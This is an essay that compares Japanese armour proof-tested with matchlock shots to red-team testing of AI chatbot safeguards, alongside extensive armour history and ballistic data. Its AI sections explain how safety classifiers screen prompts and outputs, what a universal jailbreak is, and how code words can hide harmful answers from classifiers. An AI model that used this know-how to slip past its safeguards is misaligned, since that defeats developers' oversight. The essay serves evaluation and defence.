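# Proof-testing armour and AI safeguards: Japanese bullet-tested armour and certification by real attacks

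## The armour, the AI safeguards and the question that joins them

Tameshi gusoku is Japanese armour that was tested by attack, usually with a matchlock gun, before a warrior wore it. *Tameshi* means a test and *gusoku* a full set of armour. Armourers kept the dent that the shot left in the iron so that buyers could see the plate had held.

Companies that run AI chatbots now test their safeguards in a way that looks similar. Safeguards are any measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, and the companies invite skilled people to try to break through them. If the attackers fail, the company can publish that as evidence that the safeguards work. How much trust this evidence deserves, compared with a dented breastplate, depends on what each test involved and what an outsider can see of it afterwards.

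### Guns, spears and iron plates

The most detailed account of how guns reached Japan is the *Teppōki*, or "Account of Firearms", which the Zen monk Nanpo Bunshi wrote in 1606 for the lord of Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. A large ship arrived there with more than a hundred strange-looking foreigners aboard, and their leaders sold two matchlocks to the lord at the time, Tokitaka. Two European chronicles say the Portuguese reached Japan in 1542, and historians have disagreed about the year. Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, makes a strong case for 23 September 1543. The *Teppōki* gives both the date and the day's name in the traditional East Asian sixty-day cycle, and 1543 is the only year that century in which the two match. Tsumura thinks the European accounts probably concern other voyages.

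Nanpo was impressed by the weapon, writing that at a single discharge "iron walls would be pierced", as translated in Murai's *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (2002). The island's blacksmiths copied the shape of the guns within months but could not work out how to close one end of the barrel. A foreign smith who landed the next year taught them how, and in another year or so they had made several dozen. Gunsmiths elsewhere were soon making matchlocks by the thousand, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a short history from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, and *tanegashima* became an ordinary word for the weapon.

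Armourers of the day mostly made armour by lacing small scales of iron or hardened rawhide into rows, lacquering each row into a stiff board and lacing the boards together. Gunbai's *Notes on Japanese Armor* (2018), a technical history by a blogger on Japanese warfare, describes the lacquered boards as nearly equal to solid plates and rigid enough to spread a blow along their whole length. But the laces soaked up water, froze in winter and bred lice on long campaigns. Lacing also took a great deal of time, which was a problem when whole provinces were arming at once.

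They also broke, as Ian Bottomley, who co-wrote a glossary of samurai armour for the Royal Armouries in Leeds, explained in a collectors' forum thread (Iekatsu and IBot, 2023; IBot is Bottomley's handle). After the Ōnin war of the late fifteenth century, lords recruited peasants and gave them spears, which need little training. Laced scales coped well with a sword cut or an arrow, but a concentrated spear thrust snapped the leather thongs that held a row together. Armourers then replaced each row of scales with a single iron strip. Later they riveted the strips together, and by the 1590s, according to Gunbai's dating, some were making the whole front from one plate.

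The new style was called tōsei gusoku, which Samurai Museum Berlin's *Tōsei Gusoku* (2026) translates as "contemporary complete armour". A set could weigh 20 to 25 kilograms. According to Japan Search, an online catalogue of Japanese collections, it included a helmet and guards for the arms, thighs and shins. The smith fired at the main part, the dō, which is the cuirass that covers the chest and back.

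The move from scales to plate probably began with spears and the need for quick production, and guns then pushed it further. Museums usually credit guns with the whole change. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Armor (Gusoku)*, a catalogue note on an eighteenth-century suit, says firearms made solid, bulletproof plates necessary, and the Berlin museum also puts guns first among the causes. Gunbai argues instead that iron strips were replacing scales by the early sixteenth century, whereas guns played no significant part in Japanese warfare until the 1560s. Surviving pieces are hard to date, so the sequence is less certain than he suggests, but Bottomley's point about spears supports his view. Gunbai does grant that large plates withstood bullets better than scales did.

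If smiths did not first adopt plate to stop bullets, a buyer could not assume that a plate cuirass would stop one. Only some would, and lacquer hid which ones, so cuirasses were tested with a shot. According to Samurai Museum Berlin's article on the dō, a cuirass with a test mark was worth more than one without.

### How a chatbot's safeguards work

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. This first stage of training does not reliably teach it to withhold anything. Developers therefore train it further with examples of requests it should decline, and the resulting tendency to decline is its refusal behaviour. The same network produces both answers and refusals, with no separate mechanism for blocking requests, and a request in a form unlike anything in the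 training may not be refused.

So some developers add a safety classifier as a second layer. This is a separate model that checks what the user sends, or what the chatbot writes, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one such system at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Its designers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and what to restrict. In their example about chemical weapons, permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and restricted topics include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated many example questions and answers of both kinds. The team varied these using translation, paraphrase and known attack methods, and trained the classifiers on the result.

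Suppose a pupil asks why vinegar foams when it meets baking soda. The input classifier first scores how likely the message is to be harmful. Because this is school chemistry, the score stays under the threshold and the message goes through to the model. The model's refusal behaviour could still stop it, but the question doesn't resemble anything the model has learned to decline, so it starts to explain that the acid reacts with the bicarbonate and gives off carbon dioxide.

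Meanwhile, after every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful, given only the tokens so far. This is p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), where y = 1 means the complete answer is harmful and t₁ to tₖ are the first k tokens. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off mid-sentence. For vinegar and baking soda, the estimate stays far below the threshold, and the pupil reads the explanation and sees no sign that it was checked.

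A dangerous request has to get past the input classifier, the model's own training and the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues compare these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the other slices cover them unless the holes line up. The holes rarely line up by chance, but an attacker looks for a place where they do.

A lower threshold lets the classifier stop more attacks, but it also blocks more pupils. The version that Sharma and colleagues proposed for everyday use raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by nearly 24%. These figures belong beside any result from an attack test, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass every such test and be useless, just as a breastplate thick enough to stop any bullet would be too heavy to wear.

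Anthropic has since replaced the separate input and output readers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then the reply in the light of the prompt (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). This helps because an answer that looks innocent by itself can be harmful when read with the question, for instance if the two sides have agreed on code words. Reading everything this way takes a lot of computing, so in the finished system a simpler check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first check is a simple calculation on signals that the chatbot's own network has already produced. It can be wrong often, since a false alarm there leads to a second check and not a refusal. The whole system flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs less than a fortieth of the extra computing that the exchange classifier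 alone had needed.

### Jailbreaks, and how to count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks are minor. They may work for only a single question or produce an answer too vague to use.

Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on most or all requests in a forbidden field. Sharma and colleagues require it to produce highly detailed and specific answers to "the vast majority" of queries in a field. Cunningham and colleagues, restating the definition, require only a majority, so a finding of "no universal jailbreak" may not rule out the same thing under both definitions. Developers emphasise universality because the dangerous user they have in mind is someone without expertise attempting a long technical process. That person needs help at many steps and cannot tell a wrong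 answer from a right one, so a single forbidden answer is of little use to them, but a method that works nearly every time effectively removes the safeguards.

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent in order to find its failures. Sharma and colleagues gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and paid them according to how many they got the model to answer. Consent makes red-teaming useful because the attacker reports the flaw to the owner instead of exploiting it. It also means the owner generally sets the terms and decides how much of the outcome to publish.

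Researchers usually summarise such work with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which the safeguard fails. Sharma and colleagues found that a model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training when it had no classifiers, and more than 95% when it had classifiers. If every attempt the model did not refuse is counted as a success, the rate fell from 86% to under 5%. This count somewhat overstates attackers' success, because a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful.

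The "or" in the definition is a larger problem, because it allows two measures that can give very different results. A red team might make 1,000 attempts on ten forbidden questions and fail on the first 990, then find a new method that gets answers to all ten questions in the last ten attempts. The attack success rate is 1% if measured by attempts and 100% if measured by questions. Both figures are correct, but the second is much closer to what a real attacker would care about, because the attacker can discard the 990 failures and keep the method.

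### What would count as a dent

A buyer of tested armour could touch the dent left by the test shot. The shot had hit the same iron that would cover the buyer's chest, and it came from the kind of gun the buyer feared.

Attacks leave no visible mark on software, so the pupil with the vinegar question cannot tell a classifier that has stopped ten thousand attacks from one that nobody has ever attacked. The only evidence is a record of who tried, for how long, by what methods and with what success, and that record usually belongs to the company whose product was attacked. There are reasonable grounds for not publishing all of it. Sharma and colleagues, for example, say they left out some details of their method to keep the system secure. Armourers had less reason to hide their tests, because seeing a dent did not teach an enemy how to make a better bullet.

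What could a user, a regulator or an insurer see that would justify the same trust in a safeguard? They would need different things. A user mostly has to rely on someone else's word, and needs to know whose. A regulator with the legal power could demand the full record or send in its own attackers. An insurer has to price failure, so it needs to estimate how often the safeguard will fail and how bad the result will be, and it can't estimate either just from knowing that the developer's red team did not get through.

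Even a complete and public record would describe only attacks that have already happened. People who attack AI systems change their methods, and Cunningham and colleagues treat it as typical that adversaries find new attacks against defences that used to hold. Armourers faced a much more stable threat, because stopping one lead ball did not change the next, although gunners could bring a bigger gun.

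Comparing armour with AI safeguards in this way is an analysis, not an established doctrine. The evidence about dents comes from museums, collectors and historians of Japan. Computer scientists provide the evidence about jailbreaks, and many of them work for the companies whose products they attack. Neither group set out to answer the other's question, so using evidence about one subject to draw conclusions about the other is an inference that needs its own argument.

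## How Japanese armour was tested with guns

Samurai Museum Berlin gives the fullest modern account of the test. A smith fired a matchlock at the finished cuirass and inspected the damage. If the plate held and the dent was small, he marked the inside with the date, place, distance and result. The museum credits this account to Trevor Absolon, who spent twenty years studying samurai armour, and repeats his view that such marks were the most honest certificates of quality an armour could carry.

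The museum cites only one page of Absolon's *Samurai Armour Volume I* for its outline of the test. It also lists Sakakibara Kōzan's armour handbook of 1800 as a source, but used that for construction methods and schools of smiths. Absolon has said that reliable reference material on samurai armour was hard to find in the early 1990s. The museum's outline therefore needs checking against surviving pieces, and most descriptions of those come from people who sell, collect or exhibit them.

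### From bare iron to lacquer

A smith could not tell by looking whether a plate was sound. *室町時代末期から江戸時代の鎧に用いられた鉄鋼材料の製作と加飾* (Kugiya, 2014), a doctoral thesis on the steel in Japanese armour, helps explain why. Traditional Japanese steel came out of the furnace with its carbon unevenly spread. Smiths evened it out by stacking small pieces, heating the stack and hammering it into one block, which they folded and hammered again. Kugiya had two swordsmiths do this with sensors buried in the steel. The smiths judged when to start hammering by watching for fine white sparks in the flame. Near the welds, the carbon fell from about 0.92% to about 0.25%, which makes the steel softer, and some slag stayed trapped in the joins.

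Those blocks were not armour, but Kugiya also cites a 1937 study in which Uno and Katori examined plates from an armour at Hōryūji, a temple near Nara. They found that the material and method differed from plate to plate, and they judged the forging careless. If that was typical, shooting one cuirass gave poor evidence about the next, and a buyer who wanted to know about a particular cuirass needed that one to be tested. This would explain why smiths risked damaging expensive work, though it is a guess that they reasoned this way.

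Smiths probably shot at a cuirass after assembling it but before lacquering it. Mandarin Mansion, a dealer in antique arms, describes a seventeenth-century cuirass with four dents in the breastplate and one on each side, and says its dark reddish-brown lacquer was applied after it had passed the test. This seems to conflict with Samurai Museum Berlin's description of the tested cuirass as "finished", but the word probably means that the smith had shaped and joined the plates. The museum says that a full lacquer finish often took ten to twenty layers, each dried separately, and that the process could last months. It also quotes Absolon's warning that unlacquered iron would rust to scrap within years in Japan's climate. Shooting a lacquered cuirass would have broken the coat that kept out the damp, and if the plate failed, the smith would have wasted months of lacquering along with the iron.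 Buyers could still see the dents after lacquering because lacquer is thin enough to follow their shape.

The dealer's cuirass weighs 10.5 kilograms, more than half of the suit's 18.6 kilograms. Armourers put the most iron where a hit was most likely to kill. Gunbai's *Defeating Late Japanese Armor* (2019) says the breastplate and helmet of a wealthy samurai's suit were up to 2.5 millimetres thick or even more, while the armour for the face, neck, upper arms and legs was 0.7 to 1.2 millimetres thick. By his account, only the breastplate and the bowl of the helmet were usually bulletproof, so a smith had little reason to shoot at anything else. Gunbai shows a tested helmet of the plain, head-shaped type called *zunari kabuto*, with visible bullet marks. The two side dents on the dealer's cuirass suggest that at least one smith tested more than the front.

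The museum gives no example of a recorded distance, and distance could decide the result. MLIT's *Gunners' Gear* (2022), a visitor sign for the castle town of Matsumoto, states that even heavy armour could not stop a musket ball from close range. Gunbai suggests that the best parts usually held from about ten metres. A smith could therefore make the test easier by taking a few steps back. He was also judging his own work, since none of these accounts mentions a buyer or an official being present.

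### What armourers wrote inside

The museum does not say how many cuirasses carry a written test record, and descriptions of individual pieces give little evidence of such records. The museum owns an Edo-period cuirass, made of horizontal plates, on which visitors can see test dents. Its article on the dō mentions the dents but no inscription. Mandarin Mansion describes six dents, several family crests and the state of the lining, but mentions no inscription.

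Paper lines the metal parts of the dealer's armour, and it is most damaged inside the cuirass. A test record could be on the iron underneath, but the paper would have hidden it from the buyer too, which would be odd if the record was meant as a certificate.

Inscriptions recorded in catalogues usually give a name and perhaps a date. The Ferenc Hopp Museum of Asiatic Arts' *Helmet of a samurai armour* lists the date January 1821 and the signature of Myōchin Munefusa on a helmet in Budapest. Munesuke (1642–1726), another member of the famous Myōchin family of armourers, signed every essential iron part of a suit now in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Cheaper armour often had no inscription. Kugiya examined thigh guards, sleeves, shoulder pieces and mail, found no maker's signature or owner's crest, and concluded that ordinary soldiers had probably worn them.

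Even a name inside a cuirass may have nothing to do with how it was made. In the collectors' thread *signature inside dou* (2021), a member called Iekatsu discusses a signed cuirass of the plain kind that lords lent to their foot soldiers. He explains that in the Edo period armourers of the Iwai family often repaired and refurbished such loan armour, which is why so many mediocre pieces bear Iwai inscriptions. These inscriptions are closer to repair records than to makers' guarantees. On the cuirass he discusses, someone had later punched fittings through part of the writing.

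An earlier version of the article by Samurai Museum Berlin called the test record a "stamp", and the current one calls it a "mark". A ready-made stamp could hardly give a date, place and distance that changed with every test, so an armourer would have had to write or engrave them. Absolon has handled far more armour than most people, and there is no reason to doubt that he has seen such records. But if they were routine, dealers and museums would have good reason to mention them, since a written test would raise the price and interest of a piece. Probably a few cuirasses carry a record and most tested ones have only their dents.

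### Telling a test from a battle

Without writing, someone has to decide what made the dent. The museum quotes Absolon's remark that people often take test dents for battle damage.

Lacquer is the best clue to whether a dent came from testing or battle. If the lacquer runs unbroken into the hollow, the dent came before the lacquer, and if it is cracked or chipped away around the edge, the dent probably came later. This works only if the lacquer is original. The Iwai armourers who refurbished loan armour would have handled cuirasses with real battle damage, and any they relacquered without hammering the plate flat would now look just like tested ones.

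The position and number of bullet marks also help distinguish testing from battle damage. The dealer's cuirass was hit four times on the front and once on each side. It is much more plausible that a smith fired these shots as a test than that a samurai survived all six and brought the cuirass home, though that is possible in principle. Bullets in battle also hit arms, thighs and faces, where thin plates would show holes, so a suit with several neat dents in its thickest parts and no damage elsewhere was probably tested.

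Even neat dents in the right places may be fake. The dealer Mandarin Mansion notes that the test shots on some late armours were simulated. A smith could easily have made such dents with a round-headed punch and a heavy hammer. Mandarin Mansion dates plain, heavy, bulletproof cuirasses to the early Edo period, up to about 1661–73, when samurai still expected to fight. After that, buyers wanted ornament. MLIT's *徳川将軍家の甲冑と兜*, a text on the armour of the Tokugawa shoguns, puts the change slightly earlier. It says that armour had become purely ceremonial by the mid-seventeenth century and that practical armour was needed again only in the upheavals of the mid-nineteenth. On both accounts, there was a long period when armour was not needed for fighting but a dent could still impress people.

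A dented cuirass from 1720 therefore deserves more suspicion than one from 1620. Thickness is another check, because a faker can gently dent a thin plate that a real ball would probably have pierced. Genuine test pieces should therefore be heavy. In a collectors' thread started by vajo (2021), one member posted an auction listing for a "trial helmet" of about 3.3 kilograms, about 50% heavier than the 2.2-kilogram helmet of the dealer's suit, though the listed weight may include more than the bowl. Weight can only rule out fakes, because a thick plate with hammered dents would also pass this check.

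A cuirass in the Samurai Museum Berlin's collection shows how easily people read battles into old armour. It belonged to Obata Nobusada (1540–1592), who served the warlord Takeda Shingen. Samurai Museum Berlin's *Dō* (2026) states that Obata wore it at the battles of Mimasetōge in 1569 and Mikatagahara in 1573, and that the fine cracks in its lacquer come from combat, not age. In the earlier version of the museum's other article, Obata only "may indeed" have worn the cuirass in battle, and the cracks come from either ageing or combat. The cautious version is better, since lacquer four and a half centuries old can crack from age alone. Dents pose the same problem, and most dented armour, unlike this cuirass, has no known owner or history.

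### The pieces that failed

Nearly every surviving piece of bullet-tested armour passed its test. These pieces are very weak evidence of how often Japanese armour stopped a bullet, because a smith could not sell a cuirass with a hole in it and had no reason to keep it. He could reforge the iron or cut it into smaller plates.

In vajo's thread, a member called Bugyotsuji says he has seen twenty or thirty test helmets, some tested with spears and others with musket balls. He also mentions a photograph of a helmet from Saiga with a massive hole in the front, and jokes that armour makers would not want to show clients that one, "only ones with survivable dents in them". He does not say whether a test or an enemy made the hole.

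Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a share *p* of all tested pieces held. Let *s* be the chance that a piece which held still exists today, and *f* the chance that a pierced one does. Then, among the tested pieces that still exist, the share that held is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The true survival rates are unknown, so this example assumes that 10% of the pieces that passed the test have survived and only 0.2% of those that failed. If 95% of pieces passed, 99.9% of today's survivors would be successes. If only 60% passed, the figure would still be 98.7%. In either case, a collector who examined thirty tested helmets would most likely find dents but no holes, so the collection would do little to show whether smiths failed 5% of tests or 40%.

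Only a record of all the shots, including the failures, could distinguish between these. The inscriptions that Absolon describes would not be enough even if they were common, because smiths added them after a successful test. A workshop's account book might be enough if it listed the iron that went back to the forge.

A dent is still evidence that its own plate stopped a ball, however many other plates failed and were scrapped. But a museum's dented helmets don't show that samurai helmets in general were bulletproof, because the ones that failed are missing.

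### A helmet dated 1525

An exhibit on Google Arts & Culture presents a ribbed helmet of 62 plates, signed by Myōchin Nobuie and dated 1525. It attributes the dent on the front to a matchlock bullet fired to test the helmet's strength. However, the first matchlocks in Japan are usually dated to 1543, eighteen years after the helmet.

Guns may have reached Japan before 1543, which could explain the dent. The historian Udagawa (宇田川), in *ふたたび鉄炮伝来論* ("The Arrival of Firearms Once More"), points out that the 1543 date rests on Nanpo's much later *Teppōki*, a work in praise of the lord of Tanegashima, and objects to treating that island as the only route by which guns entered the country. The criticism is fair, but one dent is not enough evidence that a matchlock reached Japan at least eighteen years before the usual date and came into the hands of someone willing to fire it at an expensive new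 helmet.

It is also unnecessary, because a date on a helmet shows at most when the helmet was made. Someone could have shot it decades later. Iron helmets stayed in use for a long time, and owners altered them freely. Royal Collection Trust's *Armour (dōmaru)* describes another 62-plate helmet with Nobuie's signature, which the trust's exhibition page dates to 1537. It has a later neck guard and sits on a suit that someone assembled from parts of two or three armours, perhaps so that the Emperor Meiji could present it to Prince Alfred in 1869. If people were still refitting a helmet after three centuries, an owner in the 1560s could well have tested a forty-year-old one against guns. Nobuie himself could have done such a test, since the trust gives his dates as about 1504 to 1554 and he would have lived for about a decade after guns arrived.

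The other serious possibility is that the signature or the date is false. Royal Collection Trust says that Nobuie's helmets were so desirable that people frequently faked his signature on helmets and other parts. The trust accepts its own helmet because the workmanship is good enough to be his, which means the signature alone could not assure a buyer of quality. Somebody who owned an anonymous helmet from the 1580s with a genuine test dent could have raised its value by adding Nobuie's name and a date from his working life. Such a forger would have been thinking about Nobuie rather than the history of firearms, and might well have chosen a date eighteen years too early for the dent. The date is also slightly suspicious because Nobuie would have been only about 21.

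A later shot is the simplest of these explanations because it requires neither forgery nor an unrecorded gun. But fakes were common, so I would not rate it much more likely than forgery. To choose between them, someone would have to compare the helmet's workmanship with pieces accepted as genuine and check whether the surface inside the dent has aged like the surface around it. That examination might also show that no bullet was involved.

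If a ball made the dent, the helmet's iron stopped it, whether the shot came later or the signature is false. But the dent cannot show that Nobuie was testing helmets with guns in 1525, and it is no evidence about his other helmets.

### Were armourers liable?

*Dō* calls the Myōchin family's signature on a cuirass "a promise with legal consequences" and says that the family was liable if a signed armour failed in combat. According to Samurai Museum Berlin, this kept the quality of their work consistent for centuries. If the signature did carry such a penalty, a buyer might have had less need for a bullet dent as proof.

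The article gives no source for the claim. It lists five books at the end, including Absolon's and Sakakibara's, but links none of them to the claim. It names no law, no penalty and no armourer who had to pay. The article is also not always careful about the family's history. It states as fact that Myōchin Munechika founded the house in 1184, while Royal Collection Trust writes only that the line is "said to reach back" to the twelfth century.

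The rule would also have been hard to apply. If the armour failed, the wearer would probably have died, and his heirs would have had to prove both that it had failed and that the signature was real. Any armour fails against a big enough gun at a short enough distance, and nobody on a battlefield was measuring either. With fakes as common as the trust says, the armourer's family could have disowned almost any pierced helmet, sometimes truthfully. Much of the signed work that survives also dates from long after the wars. Munesuke was born in 1642 and Munefusa signed his helmet in 1821. There was hardly any combat in which their armour could fail, so their signatures look more like those of artists.

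Reputation may well have given armourers a reason to sell good armour, even without legal liability. A lord who was sold bad iron could stop buying from that armourer, or do worse, and a family whose living depended on its name had good reason to protect it. Until someone produces a case or a statute, the liability claim is best left out of any account of why buyers trusted Japanese armour.

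## What a surviving shot establishes

If an armourer's signature carried no legal penalty, the dent was the best evidence a buyer had. It showed that the plate had stopped one ball, but the buyer also wanted to know whether it would stop those that enemies might fire later. A single shot can support that conclusion only if the buyer knows roughly how hard the ball hit, which they can't judge from the dent alone.

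### Testing the item or testing the design

In a proof test, the tester subjects the actual item that will be used to a load at least as severe as the one it must bear, and accepts the item if it survives. For a cuirass, this proof load depends on the gun, the ball, the powder charge and the distance.

Britain still tests guns this way. The law requires proof of every new small arm before sale. According to the Birmingham Proof House's *Proof House Services*, its staff first measure the chamber and barrel and look for faults, then fire a special cartridge that produces 25 to 30% more pressure than the limit for ordinary ammunition. A gun that survives this should also withstand ordinary cartridges, which strain it less. According to Forces News' *No catastrophic failure*, the London Proof House measures each barrel, fires it twice and measures it again. A gun fails if the measurements have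 changed, and a few times a year one blows up.

English officials were proving guns on a large scale by the sixteenth century. A note in Dillon's *A Letter of Sir Henry Lee, 1590, on the trial of Iron* (1888) cites royal accounts for the eleven months from November 1558, when the Ordnance used more than 22 hundredweight of powder (over a tonne) to prove cannon, arquebuses and pistols.

A factory that makes bulletproof vests cannot shoot every vest it sells, because a shot ruins the vest. It can shoot a few, often until they fail, and sell the others based on the results. This is a type test. Electropedia's *type test* (2001), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, defines it as a conformity test on "one or more items representative of the production". Electropedia's *routine test* (1996) defines a routine test as one that every individual machine undergoes. Proof is a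 routine test with a deliberately heavy load.

Birmingham Proof House fires every gun but can test only a sample of cartridges, because firing a cartridge uses it up. Its approval of ammunition covers only a single lot, made with components from the same batches.

A type test is reliable only if the sample resembles the pieces that go untested, and old armour, like the plates from Hōryūji, varied a great deal. Even armour from a royal workshop was uneven. Royal Collection Trust's *Arms and Armour* gives the carbon content of a suit made at Greenwich in 1585. The right shin guard contains about 0.7% carbon and most other parts 0.1 to 0.4%, while the reinforcing breastplate is little more than pure iron. The armourers seem to have tried to harden every part, but iron with so little carbon barely hardens. A test of the shin guard would have been a poor guide to the far more important breastplate.

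A proof test's result holds only while the item stays as it was when tested, though it does not depend on the item resembling any other. C.I.P.'s *Individual Proof of Weapons* (2014), the rulebook of the international commission for gun proof, therefore requires a new test after any alteration that may have weakened a gun. If the gun then fails, the testers cancel its old mark with an X. They also write a report on every gun and state what was wrong with those they rejected.

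Every dented cuirass would have failed under the London rule, because the shot had changed its shape. Armourers could be more lenient because a second ball was unlikely to land exactly in the first one's dent, whereas a gun barrel has to take the same strain in the same place thousands of times.

### Why one shot can be enough

The smith tested a cuirass with one or a few shots, though it might face many different ones in use. To see what such a small test can establish, suppose that only the ball's speed changes, while the ball itself, the place it hits and the angle stay the same. A faster ball brings more energy to the same patch of iron, so there is some speed, *v**, at which the ball just gets through, and the plate stops it at any lower speed.

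If the smith fires a ball at speed *v* and the plate holds, then *v* must be below *v**, the lowest speed at which that ball would pierce the plate. The plate would therefore also have stopped the same ball at any speed lower than *v*. The smith can conclude this from one shot, without ever finding out what *v** is.

One test shot can show that a plate will stop weaker shots because threats can be ranked in order, so that a plate that survives one will also survive every threat ranked below it. Without the ranking, the test would show only that the plate had stopped that shot. An attack test on an AI safeguard could give the same kind of guarantee only if someone could rank jailbreaks so that any safeguard that resisted a strong one would also resist all the weaker ones.

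Ranking lead balls by speed is plausible, but the ranking would fail if a fast ball broke up against the plate while a slower one stayed whole and went through. The firing tests described below give no sign of this, since balls fired with more powder pierced more steel.

The tester also has to choose a proof load near the top of what the wearer will face. In *Metallica* (1612), Sturtevant advised ironworkers to make a thing stronger than it needed to be, and modern proof cartridges use extra pressure on the same principle. But too heavy a load destroys good work. According to sixteenth-century documents, Colombo, an armourer in Brescia, spoiled a breastplate by testing it with an excessive charge. The breastplate might have stopped anything its owner was likely to face.

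### Half a teaspoon of powder

The energy of a moving ball is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Because the speed is squared, a modest loss of speed means a large loss of energy.

The Royal Armouries measured this in 1998 with a replica of an Italian matchlock of a type Henry VIII had ordered for his troops. Ian Bottomley posted the results in a forum thread that Bleed (2017) had started while planning his own matchlock tests. The last column here follows from the speeds alone, because the mass of the ball cancels out.

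| Powder charge | Average speed | Energy, as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 90 grains (5.8 g) | 520 m/s | 100% |
| 65 grains (4.2 g) | 440 m/s | 72% |
| 50 grains (3.2 g) | 379 m/s | 53% |

Bottomley gives the same speed for the average and the best shot with 90 grains, so one figure is probably wrong. With the other charges, the best shot was only 2 to 7 metres per second faster than the average. An error of that size would raise the 53% to about 55% at most.

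The largest and smallest charges differ by 2.6 grams, or roughly half a teaspoon. A smith who left that much out would have nearly halved the force of his test and could easily have changed the result. With 65 grains, the ball went cleanly through two steel sheets, each 2 millimetres thick. With 90 grains, it also began to break open the back of a third.

Nobody could work out the charge from looking at the dent alone. A deep dent can come from a strong shot at a thick plate or a weak shot at a thin one. Someone who measured the plate could make a copy and fire at it with different charges until the dents matched, but they would have to guess which ball was used and the quality of the old iron. For a buyer in a shop, a dent with no recorded charge showed little more than that somebody had fired a gun at the plate and it had held.

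Even modern records can omit the powder charge. A short summary of Richardson's *Ballistic testing of historical weapons* (1998), the published report on the tests, gives the speed of an arquebus ball as about 400 metres per second but not the charge used. On Bottomley's figures, that speed would fit a charge between 50 and 65 grains, but someone who read only the summary could not know that the same sort of gun might shoot much harder.

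A smith could easily have added a safety margin by loading more powder, since the energy in these tests rose almost in proportion to the amount of powder. If he expected enemies to load 65 grains and wanted the 25% margin that gun testers use, he would have needed about 80 grains. These figures are for an Italian gun, and a Japanese matchlock with a different barrel and ball would give different ones.

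### What old guns did to steel

The best measurements of original guns come from Graz in Austria, where the provincial armoury owns more than 7,800 muskets and pistols. Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, in *Material Culture and Military History*, describe test firings that began there in late 1988. The armoury picked sixteen guns, mostly ordinary military weapons, dating from 1571 to after 1750. Two had dangerous weaknesses in the metal, so the team fired only the other fourteen, for a total of 325 shots. They clamped the guns to a frame, weighed each charge, lit the powder electrically and tracked the balls with electronic instruments.

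The balls left the barrels at 454 metres per second on average, and most of the guns fired at between 400 and 500. The Graz team used modern hunting powder and looked for the best charge for each gun, so soldiers in the field probably got lower speeds. The difference may have been small, though. In 1742 Benjamin Robins, a pioneer of ballistics, measured an average of 509 metres per second for muskets, using the powder of his day and a heavier charge than the team's.

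Round balls slow down quickly. At Graz they lost about 2.5 metres per second for every metre over the first 24 metres. A ball that starts at the average speed therefore loses about a tenth of its energy in the first ten metres and a quarter in the first 24. In their summary, Krenn and colleagues write that the balls lost most of their energy within 30 to 50 metres. That seems too strong, because by their own figures one pistol ball had lost only about a third of its energy after 30 metres.

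A smith who took a few steps back made his test only slightly easier. If the ball from the replica matchlock slowed at the rate measured at Graz, he would have had to move back more than fifty metres to weaken the shot as much as leaving out half a teaspoon of powder would. At that distance he would also have had trouble hitting the cuirass where he wanted. At 100 metres, six of the ten long guns at Graz scattered their shots so widely that they could hit a man-sized target only by luck. If a test record left out details, the powder charge was the omission that should have concerned a buyer most.

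The team also fired at armour. From nine metres, a musket sent a 27-gram ball through 3 millimetres of modern mild steel and two layers of linen into a block of soap. The steel absorbed most of the ball's force. The hole in the soap measured 25 cubic centimetres, compared with 369 with nothing in the way, although splinters went about 8 centimetres deep.

They then fired a pistol from about 1620 at part of a genuine Augsburg horse breastplate from the 1570s, 2.8 to 3 millimetres thick. The team laid the plate over a linen-covered sandbag, which stood in for a clothed wearer, and fired from 8.5 metres. The 9.54-gram ball hit at 436 metres per second, with an energy of 907 joules. It went through the plate, lost a quarter of its mass and stopped in the linen. The team judged that a person behind the plate would have suffered only bruises.

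The plate had a hole in it, so no armourer could have sold it as proof, but it would have saved the wearer's life. A proof test needs both a load and a rule for what counts as surviving. The usual rule, which allowed a dent but no hole, was stricter than necessary for this shot.

Krenn and colleagues think the old plate did better than modern steel because the armourer had hardened it by working it cold. Perhaps he had, but the two shots they describe do not show it, because the modern steel was hit by a musket ball nearly three times as heavy as the pistol ball fired at the old plate. At the average Graz speed, the musket ball would have carried about 2,800 joules, three times the pistol ball's energy. To compare the metals, they would have had to fire the same gun at both.

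### Bullets and arrows

We can use energy to rank shots fired with the same ball, but not to rank a bullet against an arrow. Williams, in *The manufacture of armour in Medieval Europe*, tested a flat wrought-iron plate 1.9 millimetres thick, similar to cheap soldiers' armour. A sharp arrowhead needed only 80 joules to make a 5-millimetre hole in it, while a lead bullet 20 millimetres across needed 900 joules to get through. If a plate like that had stopped a 500-joule bullet, its owner would have been wrong to conclude that it was safe from a much less energetic arrow.

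A ranking of weapons may hold even where a ranking by energy fails. On these figures, a bullet needs about eleven times as much energy as an arrow to pierce the same plate. A 31-gram musket ball at the average Graz speed has about 3,200 joules, while Williams puts a longbow arrow at 80 to 100, so the musket ball has at least thirty times as much. A plate that had really stopped such a ball should therefore have stopped the arrow easily. The Royal Armouries tests support this, since no arrow or crossbow bolt pierced a single 2-millimetre sheet of steel, while the matchlock easily pierced two.

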